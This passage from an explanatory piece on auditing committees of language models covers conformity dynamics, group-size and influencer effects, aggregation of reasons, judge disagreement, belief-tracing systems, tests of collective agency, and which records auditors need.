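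½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where *β* measures conformity and *h* measures the model's own leaning.

Suppose *β* is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1. An agent whose peers are evenly split chooses the first opinion 57 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of its peers hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 11 per cent of the time. According to the formula, a large group that starts evenly split ends up with about 95 per cent holding the first opinion. In a group that starts with 90 per cent holding the second opinion, that share can stay near 88 per cent for a long time. The members are identical in both groups, so an auditor also needs to know how opinion was split at the start.

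De Marzo and colleagues call the second outcome misalignment, by which they mean only that the group has settled on the opposite of the model's usual leaning. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs they tested could produce this outcome.

Group size can matter too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word from two options. For one pair of words, individual Llama 3.1 agents favoured one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The simulations used the model's measured responses to every possible recent history, and they closely matched experiments with real models. Testing members in context can therefore predict results that tests in isolation miss.

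In a mixed committee, the auditor also needs to know which models took part. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, had models from the same family exchange meaningless labels until the group agreed on one. In all seven families tested, groups settled on the strongest model's label most often. In groups split equally between two Claude models, they settled on the stronger model's label 81 per cent of the time.

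### Reasons that no member accepts together

An explanation that the update passed all ten checks would accurately describe the software committee's verdicts, but none of its models passed the update on all ten. Different majorities passed it on different checks.

The votes on each reason set a minimum for the share of members who accept every reason, but this minimum can fall as reasons are added. It equals one minus the sum of the shares who reject each reason. If 80 per cent of members accept each of five reasons, it is possible that nobody accepts all five. A committee's explanation should therefore state how many members accept the whole argument as well as how many accept each part.

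The audit should also report dissent among the models. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used three models to look for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. In one collection, the panel confirmed 32 contradictions, only 12 of them unanimously. Before a final reclassification there were 33, and the Google model had voted against 16 of them. Replacing one of the other two models with a stricter one could have changed the total considerably.

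Members who accept the same reasons may reach different verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked models to compare two answers overall and on individual qualities. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of the individual qualities when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. In one comparison of advice on home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 even though they agreed on the qualities. An auditor therefore can't reliably infer a member's verdict from its list of reasons.

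### Tracing a change of position

A debate transcript may not show why a member changed its position. The member may have responded to a good argument, echoed another member, or reacted to a change in its prompt. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping each agent's position outside the language model.

Their system splits incoming messages into separate arguments. It records whether each argument supports or opposes the proposition and rates its strength from 0 to 1. It then calculates

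*L* = sum of ±ln(1 + strength × weight),

with a plus sign for supporting arguments and a minus sign for opposing ones. The agent's position is 2/(1 + e^(−*L*)) − 1, which runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The language model writes its next message to match this position.

Each argument has a weight, called anchoring if the agent starts with the argument and uptake if it encounters the argument later. Suppose an agent starts with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an anchoring of 0.5, which puts its position at 0.17. It then reads an opposing argument of strength 0.9. With an uptake of 1, its position falls to −0.15, but with an uptake of 0.2 it falls only to 0.09. An auditor can identify the argument that caused the change and recalculate the position without it. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, the system counts only the stronger, so an agent gains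 nothing by repeating an argument.

Yang and colleagues also applied the formula to 2,495 records of people whose opinions researchers had measured before and after online discussions. Its typical error was 0.466, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. For people who moved in the direction of the arguments they received, the formula's error was 0.395, compared with 0.718 from assuming no change, but identifying these people requires knowing their final opinions.

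The system can reliably trace changes in an agent's position because its formula determines that position. Auditors can therefore check a committee member built this way, but they can't use the system to find out what changed an ordinary model's position. Yang and colleagues tested it only in two-agent discussions, not in larger committees.

### Does the committee act as one agent?

Philosophers disagree about whether explaining a group's behaviour ever requires attributing attitudes to it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a more practical test. They count a group as an agent if treating it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after somebody changes its members or circumstances. Any system can be described as an agent that is indifferent to everything, so they exclude cases where the supposed agent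 never responds to changes.

They illustrated the test by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results with a simpler model, which treated each country as one agent. They compared its errors with those from assuming that pollution would stay the same:

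| How each country decided | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total benefit | 95.0% |
| Take the median vote | 88.6% |
| Let a randomly chosen citizen decide | −9.3% |

The voting rule therefore affects how well the single-agent model works. The first result follows partly from the setup, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives the same kind of formula that the single-agent model uses. In the last case, much of the outcome depends on which citizen is drawn, which the single-agent model can't predict.

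Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly, that a group is not an agent in their sense if no member adjusts its strategy when the situation changes and the simpler description keeps all the information on which the group acts.

They suggest using the framework to check whether models that are supposed to debate each other are really working together, but they have not tested it on language models. An auditor could try something similar with the committee that checks a shop's chatbot replies. If the auditor reverses the earlier ruling that a delivery date is a promise, a committee that acts as one agent should start allowing replies with delivery dates, unless it has another reason to block them.

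### What to record

An auditor can carry out most of these checks only if the developer has kept the right information:

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The aggregation rule as code, including thresholds and tie-breaks | Recalculate the verdict |
| The questions, their order and the logical links between them | Look for contradictions and effects of order |
| Each member's complete judgment set before and after discussion | Separate the effect of the rule from the effect of discussion |
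| The model and version behind each member | Find out whether a verdict depended on one model |
| The instructions, messages and earlier work each member saw | Test members under the same conditions |
| Past verdicts, with dates and any withdrawals | Check consistency over time |

If a language model combines the members' answers, the auditor should repeat that step several times and report how often the verdict changes.

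To check consistency over time, a program has to compare each new verdict with all the earlier ones still in force, taken together, because comparing verdicts in pairs can miss a contradiction. If the shop's committee had approved the reply that gave a delivery date, that verdict would have been compatible with either of its earlier rulings but not with both. The program also needs a record of which rulings the committee has withdrawn, since a change of policy is not a contradiction. For committees that report probabilities, Kotawala's test of coherence can make the same check.

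### When testing the members is enough

Many committees vote on unconnected questions and need a much simpler audit. Their majority verdicts can't contradict each other, and the result on each question depends only on the members' answers to it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three models to judge separate pass-or-fail statements. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 agreed on 88.9 per cent of them, and in those cases the third judge could not affect the majority. Other pairs agreed less often, so the benchmark kept all three judges.

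Near-copies are also easier to audit. If three copies of a model give identical answers to every question in 97 per cent of cases, any rule that satisfies unanimity preservation must return those answers in those cases, so testing one copy predicts at least 97 per cent of the verdicts.

However, this works only if the copies answer separately. Most of Vaid's teams and all of De Marzo and colleagues' groups consisted of copies of one model, yet members changed their behaviour when they saw one another's answers. This influence is sometimes too weak to change the outcome. When De Marzo and colleagues asked copies of Gemma 3 27B to choose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group always came to favour renewables, even if nearly all its members started out favouring fossil fuels. For a majority vote over forty separate samples on a single question, an auditor needs little more than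 the model, the prompt and the votes.
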